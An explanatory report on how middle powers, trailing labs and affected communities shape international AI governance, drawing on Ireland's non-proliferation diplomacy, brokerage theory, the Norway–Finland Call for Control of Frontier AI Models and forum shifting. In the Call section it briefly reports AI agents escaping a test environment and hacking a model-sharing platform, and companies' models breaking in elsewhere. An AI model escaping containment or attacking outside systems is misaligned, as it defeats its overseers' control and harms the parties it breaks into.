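# How smaller states, trailing AI labs and affected communities can shape international AI governance

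## Who dominates AI governance and who is on the margin

International AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices through which governments, companies and international bodies guide the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It affects almost every country, but the dominant actors (the United States, China and the companies that build the most capable models) make most of the decisions. Smaller states, trailing AI labs and communities harmed by AI have all tried to change the rules, with varying success.

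Political scientists call such a collection a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the usual definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that lead actors in one field of international relations to expect much the same of each other. Krasner allowed these to be implicit, so a regime does not need a treaty. This matters for AI because most of what states have agreed on it is non-binding.

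No single body runs the AI regime. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, treats it as a "regime complex", meaning a set of arrangements whose mandates overlap. Its main layers are:

- Company decisions: AI firms choose what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.
- National and regional laws: governments regulate their own markets, as the EU does with its AI Act, and restrict exports, as the US does with advanced chips.
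- US–China talks: the two governments discuss AI with each other, and no third state has a seat.
- Summits: governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026, with voluntary declarations as the usual product.
- UN bodies: the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, adopted recommendations on AI ethics in 2021, and a UN scientific panel on AI first met in July 2026.
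- Technical standards: specialist organisations agree on common methods for building, describing and testing AI systems.

Scholars disagree about who is in charge. Michal Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states are. Companies and campaign groups now attend many of the meetings, but states still set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and decide how to carry them out. Chesterman puts more weight on the firms, because they make the most important choices about leading models. The two views are more compatible than they first appear, because Natorski is describing who controls the international documents, while Chesterman is describing who controls the technology those documents are about.

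Some states can still intervene in that second area. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, a US export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Users abroad lost access because of an order their own governments could not vote on or veto.

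### Where the computing power, money and models are

Three sets of figures give a sense of the concentration. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from a research group that tracks the industry, includes an October 2026 estimate of where AI chips have ended up, based on customs records and Chinese domestic production. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI's staff pick for technical advances, historical importance or citations. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* totals the venture capital AI firms received.

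| Measure | Period | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by destination of chips (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% in all |
| Notable AI models released (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5, Europe 2 |
| Venture capital received by AI firms (OECD) | 2025 | 75% | 5% | EU 6%, UK 5% |

None of these figures is exact. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, with a wide margin of error. Venture capital figures leave out what governments and established companies spend from their own budgets, so they probably understate China's investment in particular. The model counts have also changed, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry has since given 2025 totals of 59 for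 the US, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The order of the countries is the same in both counts.

China is far behind the United States in AI revenue but close in model performance. Its six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. But in March 2026, the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI. No other country was similarly close to the United States in both the number and quality of its models.

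AI is just as concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use, so a leading lab can still depend on other companies' chips. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one.

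Funding has since become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43% of all startup funding worldwide, according to the Crunchbase data in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Brookings puts the expected capital spending of the five big cloud owners at more than $700 billion for 2026. By comparison, the European Commission's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI computing centres offered at most €10 billion of public money.

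### Being on the margin is relative

A peripheral actor is a state, company or community that is affected by the AI regime but has little control over its main rules or over frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). Most states fit this description. In 2024, as Chesterman notes, the UN reviewed the seven most important non-UN international AI initiatives and found that only the G7 members belonged to all of them, while a hundred other states belonged to none.

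Still, who is central and who is marginal depends on the question. In *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, Tom Long observes that half a century of debate over what counts as a small state has produced more fragmentation than consensus, and he proposes looking at unequal relationships instead. A state can be weak towards one partner but strong towards another, and its strength can also vary by issue.

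The EU had only one notable AI model in 2025, from France. But Brookings, which is otherwise scathing about Europe's efforts, accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The Netherlands, a small country, is home to ASML, which supplies the lithography machines that makers of advanced chips depend on. The dominant actors are also vulnerable, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres.

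Companies and communities also have to be judged case by case. Mistral, the leading French AI lab, is a national champion in France but a customer of Nvidia and Microsoft elsewhere. A community can be on the margin however powerful its government is. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, accuses technology corporations and major powers of exploiting local labour and resources in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bolivia. A neighbourhood or a group of workers in the United States may have no more say over a model's release than people in those countries.

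### Why "middle power" has no agreed meaning

Much of the debate about AI outside the US and China concerns "middle powers", usually meaning states that are less powerful than those two but still have notable economic, technical or diplomatic resources. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reported in January 2026 that the term had no consensus definition, accepted thresholds or agreed list of members. In principle it could cover most of the G20, but India expects to be a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging" power, and France and the UK, which have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, may see the label as a demotion.

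Some people define a middle power by its resources, such as population or economic output. Others define it by conduct, as a state that builds coalitions, solves shared problems and acts independently of any patron. Carnegie leans towards including conduct and admits that this makes the category subjective. It also makes some findings circular. If a state must be an effective coalition-builder to count as a middle power, then the finding that middle powers build effective coalitions is true by definition. A definition based on resources avoids this problem but requires an arbitrary cut-off.

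Lists of middle powers in AI differ accordingly. *Capability club*, a February 2026 proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), counts the EU as a middle power alongside Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. GIGA discusses the EU together with the US and China because of its weight in regulation. It puts Australia in the same tier as Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, one below Canada and Japan. Claims about what "middle powers" want or can do are therefore hard to assess without knowing which states the writer means.

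### Three sources of power for weak states

It is more useful to ask what a weak state can use to gain influence than which states count as small. Tom Long's *Small states, great power?* (2017) starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The amount of power is how much A's action raises the probability that B changes its behaviour. Long then asks what a state's power rests on, how the state uses it and what range of behaviour it can affect, and uses the answers to distinguish three types of power.

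Long uses the term particular-intrinsic power for the power a state draws from an asset of its own, such as Panama's canal. The state can promise to share the asset or threaten to withhold it, but its influence tends to be limited to matters close to the asset unless it can link other issues to it. In AI, South Korean firms are among the leaders in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and American technology companies rely on it. Having such an asset gives a state only potential power. Long recalls that in the early history of Middle Eastern oil, the British and Americans who extracted it gained more power from it than the states where it was found. Brookings advises South Korea, Japan and Europe against using their positions in the chip industry to pressure others, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

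Derivative power comes from a relationship with a great power. The smaller state lobbies its patron, reframes the issue or hints that it might defect. This can work because an issue that is vital to a small government may be minor to Washington, which loses little by making a small concession. The gains can be large, but the smaller state gives up control over the outcome.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, gives its members a place in a framework that covers minerals, chips, computing and models, but it may also narrow their choices. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on an undated draft letter in which the US State Department would have told governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with its own. The letter appeared to target an AI cooperation organisation that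 China had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had signed up to both. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Membership in Pax Silica also does not prove influence without a case in which a member changed American policy.

Small states can gain collective power by working with other states that are not great powers, either through a permanent institution where each has a vote or through a temporary coalition. Long thinks that when a great power's fundamental interests are at stake, it will probably override a coalition of small states in the short run. Such groups do better at persuading third countries and at shaping issues on which others have not yet decided what they want. ECFR has proposed a club of this kind for AI, which does not exist yet. Its members would share the costs of developing advanced models and give each other access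 to their computing centres. ECFR suggests starting with this cooperation and leaving regulation for later, because most of the candidates currently have little interest in regulating. That fits Long's observation that a coalition holds together more easily on one issue than on many.

States can combine these types, and large states use them too. With some care, Long's scheme can also be applied to other actors. A trailing lab has models it can release or hold back. An affected community usually has nothing a major power needs, so it depends more on allies and numbers.

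### Four levels of influence

Having a source of power is one thing and having an effect is another. Effects on the AI regime come at four levels:

- Agenda: an issue that the dominant actors had ignored gets a place in their discussions or in an international forum.
- Agreed text: a declaration, resolution, standard or treaty contains wording that it would otherwise have lacked.
- Conduct: the US, China or a leading company does something different.
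- Distribution: benefits or harms fall on different people than before.

The record on autonomous weapons suggests that getting an issue onto the international agenda does not necessarily lead to agreed limits. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013, the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons took up the subject in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. This was a success in agenda-setting, but Chesterman calls the progress halting at best, with long disputes over what counts as an autonomous weapon, and notes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept limits, even non-binding ones. Written limits may threaten these states' interests in a way that discussion does not.

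Agreed text, in turn, may not change conduct. The dominant actor can decline to sign, as the US did at the 2025 Paris summit. The UK also declined, while GIGA counts 62 countries that signed the summit's statement. A text may also commit states but not the companies that make many of the decisions in question. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed themselves to making their digital legislation comply with international law. As Chesterman points out, they only called on technology companies to respect human rights, and the companies did not sign the compact.

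The difference between influencing how AI companies behave and gaining a share of the industry gets less attention. European rules have changed the behaviour of American technology companies, but AI firms in the EU received 6% of the world's AI venture capital in 2025. Rules about how companies treat their users can help a government that wants safer products, but they don't move the industry to Europe. A government that wants a share of the profits needs other measures.

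A change at one level also does not require success at earlier levels. GIGA notes that people in Africa use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in education and agriculture. Those benefits reached them without a summit declaration, and they are not evidence that African governments influenced anyone. A change does not prove influence at any level, because a dominant actor may change course for its own reasons just after a smaller one has asked it to. Long raises this problem for derivative power, where a researcher has to show that the great power would have acted differently without the small state's efforts. This usually means reconstructing the decision step by step, and Long found only a handful of studies that had tried.

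## Convening, drafting and mediating between rivals

A state with no frontier AI can influence the rules by doing diplomatic work that the dominant actors cannot or will not do. It can host talks, chair them, write the first draft or carry proposals between governments that distrust each other. Influence that comes from connecting such governments is called brokerage.

A broker needs the rivals to trust it, or at least to believe it is not working for the other side. It also needs enough expertise to write a workable text. It shows its draft privately to the governments that could block it, changes the wording to meet their objections, and looks for a procedure that lets the reluctant ones go along. Drafting gives the broker some control over the result, because whoever writes the first draft largely decides what everyone else argues about. But the broker can't make anyone sign, and the concessions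 that win signatures can leave the text with little substance.

### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Between 1958 and 1961, Ireland, which had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear industry, persuaded the UN General Assembly to call for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Aiken Factor*, by the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll for the Wilson Center, follows the campaign through Irish diplomatic papers. Talks on nuclear disarmament were stuck, so Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, proposed a smaller first step in which states with nuclear weapons would not pass them on and, in exchange, states without them would not make any.

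Ireland had some standing with both sides in the Cold War. It was anti-communist but outside NATO, and its anti-colonial history appealed to many African and Asian governments. Its main problem was with friendly governments, because the US was planning to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies and Aiken's proposal seemed to threaten this. Declassified papers described in the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* show that American diplomats opposed the idea at first. In October 1958 Aiken withdrew the draft resolution and asked for a vote on just one paragraph, which said that more nuclear-armed states would make peace harder to keep. It passed with 37 votes in favour and none against, but 44 states abstained, including the Western-aligned ones.

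Aiken tried again every year. The Assembly adopted Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the 1960 text asked only for temporary and voluntary restraint. Irish opposition politicians complained that a tiny country should leave such matters to the great powers, and the prime minister had to defend Aiken in parliament. John F. Kennedy became US president in 1961, and his administration was willing to override its allies' objections. Ireland now asked for an international agreement.

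In *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential report, the Irish delegate Ronan (1961) describes how Ireland got this stronger text adopted. The Irish gave early drafts to American, British, French, Canadian and Japanese diplomats in Dublin, and to the Polish and Soviet delegations in New York. To please the Soviet Union, they moved a mention of inspection from the resolution's main request to its preamble. They turned down a late improvement from El Salvador because other delegations had already seen the text. France would still have abstained in a vote, so the Irish arranged for a Peruvian delegate to propose adopting the resolution without one. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 4 December 1961.

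On the same day, the Assembly passed a Swedish resolution on the same subject. It asked the Secretary-General to find out on what terms states would promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or host another country's. NATO was arranging such hosting at the time, and the US, the UK and several of their allies voted against the resolution, but it passed by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. Ireland had refused to co-sponsor it because it did not want to ask states to give up an ally's protection. Ireland's own resolution won the consent of the main Western nuclear powers by leaving out that question, which mattered most to them.

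### What Ireland added to what the superpowers wanted

Ireland deserves only part of the credit for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Ronan thought the chances of a stronger text were better in 1961 because both superpowers had already mentioned the issue in their disarmament declarations. India's delegate pointed out that an Indian diplomat had raised the problem in 1956, two years before Aiken did. After 1961 the Irish deliberately stayed out of the detailed negotiations, which took place in a Geneva committee co-chaired by the US and the Soviet Union.

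The superpowers also had reasons of their own. They shared an interest in preventing others from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The political scientists Coe and Vaynman describe the treaty as partly a cartel, in which the two superpowers colluded to coerce states that would not comply. They add that the superpowers could do this only because most states complied voluntarily, in return for something. In a discussion published by ISSF, a forum on international security studies, Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of why the superpowers colluded. He puts more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and on the growing balance between the two arsenals, but his explanation, like the others, depends little on Ireland.

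Ireland's strongest claim to have shaped the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on its early work and the treaty's wording. Aiken got the issue onto the UN's agenda while the US still opposed this, and the exchange proposed in 1958 survived into the treaty. *Fighting Proliferation* links the treaty's first two articles, and arguably the third, to the Irish resolutions. Later articles dealt with other concerns, including peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. An uncompromising draft would probably have failed in 1961, so Irish skill mattered for that resolution, but it is much less clear that the treaty depended on it.

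Lottaz and Iwama note in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* that, among other neutral states, Sweden contributed heavily to the Geneva talks and Finland was the first to sign the treaty. They argue that the balance between the two blocs gave states outside them room to play a role.

### Tran's theory of brokerage in AI

The rivalry between the US and China might create similar room today. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that it does, and that brokers are more valuable because AI models are hard to understand. Tran focuses on "technological swing states", which have real technical and political capacity and ties to both powers but can't impose rules on anyone.

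Even full access to a model may not reveal why it produces a given output. Companies and governments also have commercial and security reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as testing, audits and certification, much as they approve medicines without knowing exactly how each one works. This shifts authority towards whoever runs trusted procedures. If the US and China cannot check each other's AI capabilities or promises, a third state with credible institutions could do some of the checking, or translate between their rules.

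Tran describes three mechanisms and illustrates each with one country:

| Country | Mechanism | Source of its position | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay and hedging: putting off commitments that would be hard to reverse | Memory chips, and dependence on both the US and China | US waivers for Korean chip plants in China |
| Singapore | Selective alignment: working with different partners on different issues | Data centres, undersea cables and a reputation for sound regulation | An AI governance framework, first issued in 2019, that industry groups have used as a template |
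| India | Normative intermediation: changing how others define the problem | Ties to developing countries and to US-led groups | Development language at the 2023 G20 summit |

The South Korean example shows the clearest effect on a dominant actor. After the US restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies more time, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Tran also counts South Korea's top-tier status under an American plan for AI export controls, but the US government dropped that plan in May 2025, before most of it applied. Winning exemptions for its own companies also isn't brokerage in the usual sense, because South Korea was bargaining for itself rather than connecting two parties.

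Singapore does connect different systems of rules. Its framework draws on principles from the OECD, technical standards and the data-protection rules of its Southeast Asian neighbours. Industry groups use it, which is evidence that it influences practice, at least in the region. Tran does not show that Washington or Beijing changed a rule because of the framework. None of the three cases includes the theory's central situation, in which one rival relies on a third country's audit to check the other's AI.

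Tran says that India used its G20 presidency to move the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and that the agreed language carried over into later AI negotiations. This is plausible, since a chair has unusual control over the agenda. But many developing countries wanted the same language, and Tran doesn't trace particular phrases from an Indian draft to a later text, as Ronan's report makes it possible to do for Ireland.

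Tran acknowledges some of these limits, claiming no full causal theory and allowing that the three states may not have followed a deliberate strategy. The choice of cases is another weakness. All three countries are meant to illustrate successful use of a mechanism, so the comparison can't show why a similarly placed state might fail. The paper is better evidence that these governments are active and well connected than that they have changed what the US or China does.

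A recent agreement also bears on how flexible the three states still are. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* lists South Korea, Singapore and India among the signatories of a declaration under Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative. Signing is consistent with selective alignment, since it doesn't rule out working with China on other matters, but it is also consistent with all three moving closer to the US. Better evidence would be whether they make commitments of similar weight to China, and whether Washington tolerates it.

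### Singapore's research priorities and its playbook

Singapore's recent work on AI safety is closer to mediation than the example in Tran's paper is. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions, to discuss which safety problems most needed work. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and keep control of them after release.

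The participants looked for research that rivals could share without giving up an advantage, just as competing aircraft manufacturers all benefit from sharing safety information. This let Singapore avoid the harder question of who should limit their AI development. The participants agreed on a list, but they were mostly researchers, who can't commit their governments. It is also hard to know whether any lab moved money or staff as a result, since many were already working on problems on the list.

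Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States in September 2024 through the digital arm of the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group with more than 100 members. The playbook collects members' experience of adopting and governing AI with few specialists and little money. It may help those governments directly, whatever the US and China do. It also makes other small states familiar with Singapore's officials and methods, which is useful when Singapore next wants support for a proposal.

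### What hosts added in Seoul and New Delhi

South Korea co-hosted the May 2024 AI summit with the UK. The first summit, at Bletchley Park, had concentrated on safety. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU named innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. The South Korean science minister also promised to share the country's work on low-power chips to reduce AI's energy use, which brought one of the host's own industrial interests into the discussion.

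The more lasting result was a promise by sixteen AI companies, including one from China, to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do about them. Governments were still citing these commitments in November 2026. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the summit, so the hosts mainly spread an existing practice to more companies. The UK had also been pressing for this practice, and it's unclear how much credit South Korea deserves.

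India, which hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, gave more attention to access to AI and its uses in poorer countries. Both the US and China endorsed the final declaration, although the US had refused to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. This was an achievement for the host, but the declaration was voluntary and contained few commitments for either country, and an American official at the same summit rejected global governance of AI outright. Ireland had also dropped contentious points to get everyone's agreement in 1961, but its resolution still called for a treaty with specified obligations.

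### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland tried something closer to the Irish approach on 21 September 2026, when Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at UN headquarters during the General Assembly.

Security incidents at AI companies that summer had given them an opportunity to act. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in the days before the launch. Støre said that the initiative was a response to concerns from within AI companies, according to Anews'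 *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is under a page long and has three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
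- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The Call itself is much more cautious. It does not ask for a slowdown, and the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it neither defines the thresholds nor sets up a testing regime. The Call also, oddly, asks companies to make testing mandatory, which only governments can do.

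The 22 original signatories were the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the president of the European Commission. The countries were Norway, Finland, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This unusually varied group included democracies, autocracies, close American allies and a member of China's new AI organisation.

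The countries that did not sign matter at least as much as those that did. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea had not signed either, so Singapore was the only one of Tran's three swing states on the list. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reported an interview in which a Norwegian broadcaster asked the country's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. Micaelsen conceded that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool available when a few companies in a few countries lead the field.

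### What followed the Call

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call on the day it launched. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, he also urged member states to explore the proposed institution, in almost the same words as the Call. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was more reserved, describing the Call as "just a call to action" but also a possible sign that middle powers were learning to coordinate. It argued for a larger UK role. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not joined the Call but had promised to seek a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

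The most substantial follow-up came from France. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together for what became the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. All of these governments except France had signed the Norwegian–Finnish Call, and it remains unclear whether France has since endorsed it. The Paris declaration mentions the earlier Call as part of its groundwork, but signing the declaration does not count as endorsing that Call.

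The Paris signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau agrees with the declaration's contents but expects it to fail without regulators to enforce it.

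Three days later, Norway and the UK signed a statement on AI that creates no legal obligations. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes plans to share testing methods and to look for ways the two countries' international initiatives could reinforce each other. This could bring the Norwegian effort closer to Burnham's G20 plan.

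### How much influence the Call has had

The Call has had some effect on the international agenda. Twenty governments from several regions endorsed the idea of an institution that would act when AI reaches agreed thresholds, and the UN Secretary-General backed it. But AI safety itself was already on the agenda. American and Chinese officials had pledged the day before the launch to hold further talks on it, and the Security Council was about to meet to discuss AI.

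Its influence on agreed text is modest so far. The Paris declaration cites it alongside several other efforts, including the Seoul commitments and a G7 meeting, and also addresses independent evaluation and incident reporting. These ideas were common before September, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The Paris signatories list three areas of consensus, and a new international institution is not among them. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of formal negotiations to create one.

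Ireland's first attempt in 1958 also looked weak after ten weeks, and it took a decade to produce a treaty. But Aiken had offered the nuclear powers a bargain that suited them, in which they would keep their weapons while others promised not to build any. The Call offers the US and China nothing comparable. It would open their companies' models to outside scrutiny, and the only benefit it names for them is lower risk for everyone. That may be enough if both governments become as frightened of AI as the superpowers were of nuclear war, but Norway and Finland can't create that fear through good drafting.

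There is little evidence that the Call changed the conduct of AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted independent evaluation in Paris seven weeks later, but they had already been moving towards it. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier AI on 14 September, Anthropic announced a partnership on independent evaluation on 18 September, and OpenAI released its own safety proposals on the day of the launch. The companies' worries seem to have prompted the Call.

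The Call also has not visibly changed who benefits from AI or who is exposed to its risks. The signatories said that countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which would be valuable to countries such as Kenya or Moldova, but they did not say who would pay for it.

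## Winning majorities and moving issues to another forum

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models can't achieve much unless the US and China agree to it. Weaker states can also take an issue to a body where they outnumber the powers that oppose them. The obvious one is the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and most resolutions need only a simple majority of the states voting for or against. A majority can set up a committee, start treaty negotiations or endorse a principle. It can't make the US government or an AI company do anything, because the Assembly's resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations.

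Forum shifting means moving an issue from one international body to another whose rules or membership favour whoever moves it. It is most useful when a coalition can bring its gains from the second body back to the first, where the binding rules are.

### How forum shifting works

The best-known account of this tactic is legal scholar Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004), a study of international rules on patents and other intellectual property. Powerful states used the tactic first. In the 1980s the US and the European Community wanted stronger protection than they could get at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency where developing countries were numerous enough to resist. They took the subject to global trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return and where states that broke the rules would risk trade sanctions. The talks produced TRIPS,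 an intellectual property agreement that took effect when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded in 1995.

Developing countries then used the same tactic against TRIPS. Helfer follows them into bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. The process has roughly four steps:

1. A coalition loses, or can't get a hearing, in the body that makes the binding rules.
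2. It raises the same problem in a body with a different purpose, where officials are more sympathetic or votes are easier to win.
3. It uses that body to produce reports, resolutions or treaties that conflict with the established rules. Helfer calls these "counterregime norms".
4. It takes them back to the first body as grounds for changing the rules or interpreting them differently.

The process can stop at the third step. Helfer notes that a shift to another forum may act as a safety valve, when powerful states let an issue go to a weak body because nothing that happens there will hurt them much.

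### Patents and AIDS medicines

TRIPS obliged WTO members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years in all fields of technology, including medicines, which many developing countries had excluded from patents. Governments could still issue compulsory licences, which let another manufacturer make a patented product without the owner's permission, but the conditions were open to dispute. In 2000, the drug combinations that keep people with HIV alive cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. When South Africa passed a law to make medicines cheaper, 39 drug companies sued the South African government and the US put trade pressure on it.

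Developing countries had already begun to raise the problem outside the WTO. In 1996 the World Health Assembly asked the World Health Organization (WHO), which it governs, to study how the WTO agreements affected access to medicines. The WHO published a guide to the freedom TRIPS left to governments, and in 1999 the Assembly told it to keep monitoring the health effects of trade agreements. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution on access to medicines by 52 votes to none, with only the US abstaining. The drug companies dropped their South African case the same month. At the start of April, African governments had asked the WTO's TRIPS council for a special session on medicines, which took place in June.

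John Odell and Susan Sell, in *Reframing the Issue* (2006), try to explain why these countries got more from the WTO than their small share of world trade would predict. The drug industry had presented the copying of patented drugs as theft. The coalition, with campaign groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam, presented it as a way for governments to save lives in an epidemic. Voters and journalists in rich countries could follow that argument without knowing any patent law, so opposing it became embarrassing for their governments. The group of around 60 governments that had agreed on a common draft also stayed together, even though the US offered separate concessions to the poorest countries and to sub-Saharan Africa.

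Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White (2001) argued the other side in the medical journal *JAMA*. They looked for patents on 15 AIDS drugs in 53 African countries and found them in only about a fifth of the possible drug-country combinations. They concluded that poverty and a lack of aid did more than patents to keep people from treatment. This was a serious objection, but the drugs had much wider patent protection in South Africa, which had more people with HIV than any other country. A country without patents also needed a manufacturer elsewhere to make the cheaper version.

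The coalition had other advantages besides reframing. In October 2001, after letters containing anthrax killed several Americans, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic. This made it awkward for the US to tell African governments not to do the same for AIDS drugs. The WTO also works by consensus, so developing countries could hold up the new round of trade talks that the US badly wanted after failing to start one in Seattle in 1999. It is hard to know how far the new framing would have got them without that leverage.

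On 14 November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health". The Doha Declaration confirmed that each government could choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counted as a national emergency. It also let the poorest countries wait until 2016 to enforce patents on medicines.

Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues (2018), in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, found 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used or planned to use the flexibility in TRIPS. Of these, 100 involved compulsory licences or similar government orders. The cheapest AIDS drug combinations fell to around $100 a year or less within a decade. The Doha declaration was only part of the reason. The Indian manufacturer Cipla had offered a combination for $350 a year in February 2001, nine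 months before the declaration, and foreign donors later paid for much of the treatment.

The declaration worked less well for countries with no drug factories. TRIPS required compulsory licences to mainly supply the domestic market, which made it hard to import drugs made under these licences. WTO members created a way round this in 2003, but the procedure was so cumbersome that only Rwanda used it in the first 15 years. The US also moved the issue again by negotiating trade deals with individual countries, and these deals contained stricter patent rules than TRIPS.

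### Moving tax from the OECD to the UN

Developing countries are trying to replace the OECD as the main forum for international tax rules. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich, has led work on these rules for decades. It has let many other countries into its talks since 2016, but some complain that the members had already settled the main questions. African governments, led by Nigeria, took the subject to the UN.

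In November 2023, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic matters, approved a draft resolution that led to talks on a UN tax convention. The vote was 125 to 48 with nine abstentions, according to VATupdate's *UN Second Committee approves draft resolutions on international tax cooperation* (2023). Almost all the opponents were rich countries, including the members of the EU. The committee also rejected a British amendment by 107 votes to 55.

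In December 2024 the full Assembly approved the terms of the negotiations by 119 votes to nine. The EU's members, previously opposed, abstained, probably because the talks were now going ahead with or without them. In February 2025 the US delegation walked out of the first negotiating session and invited others to follow, but none did.

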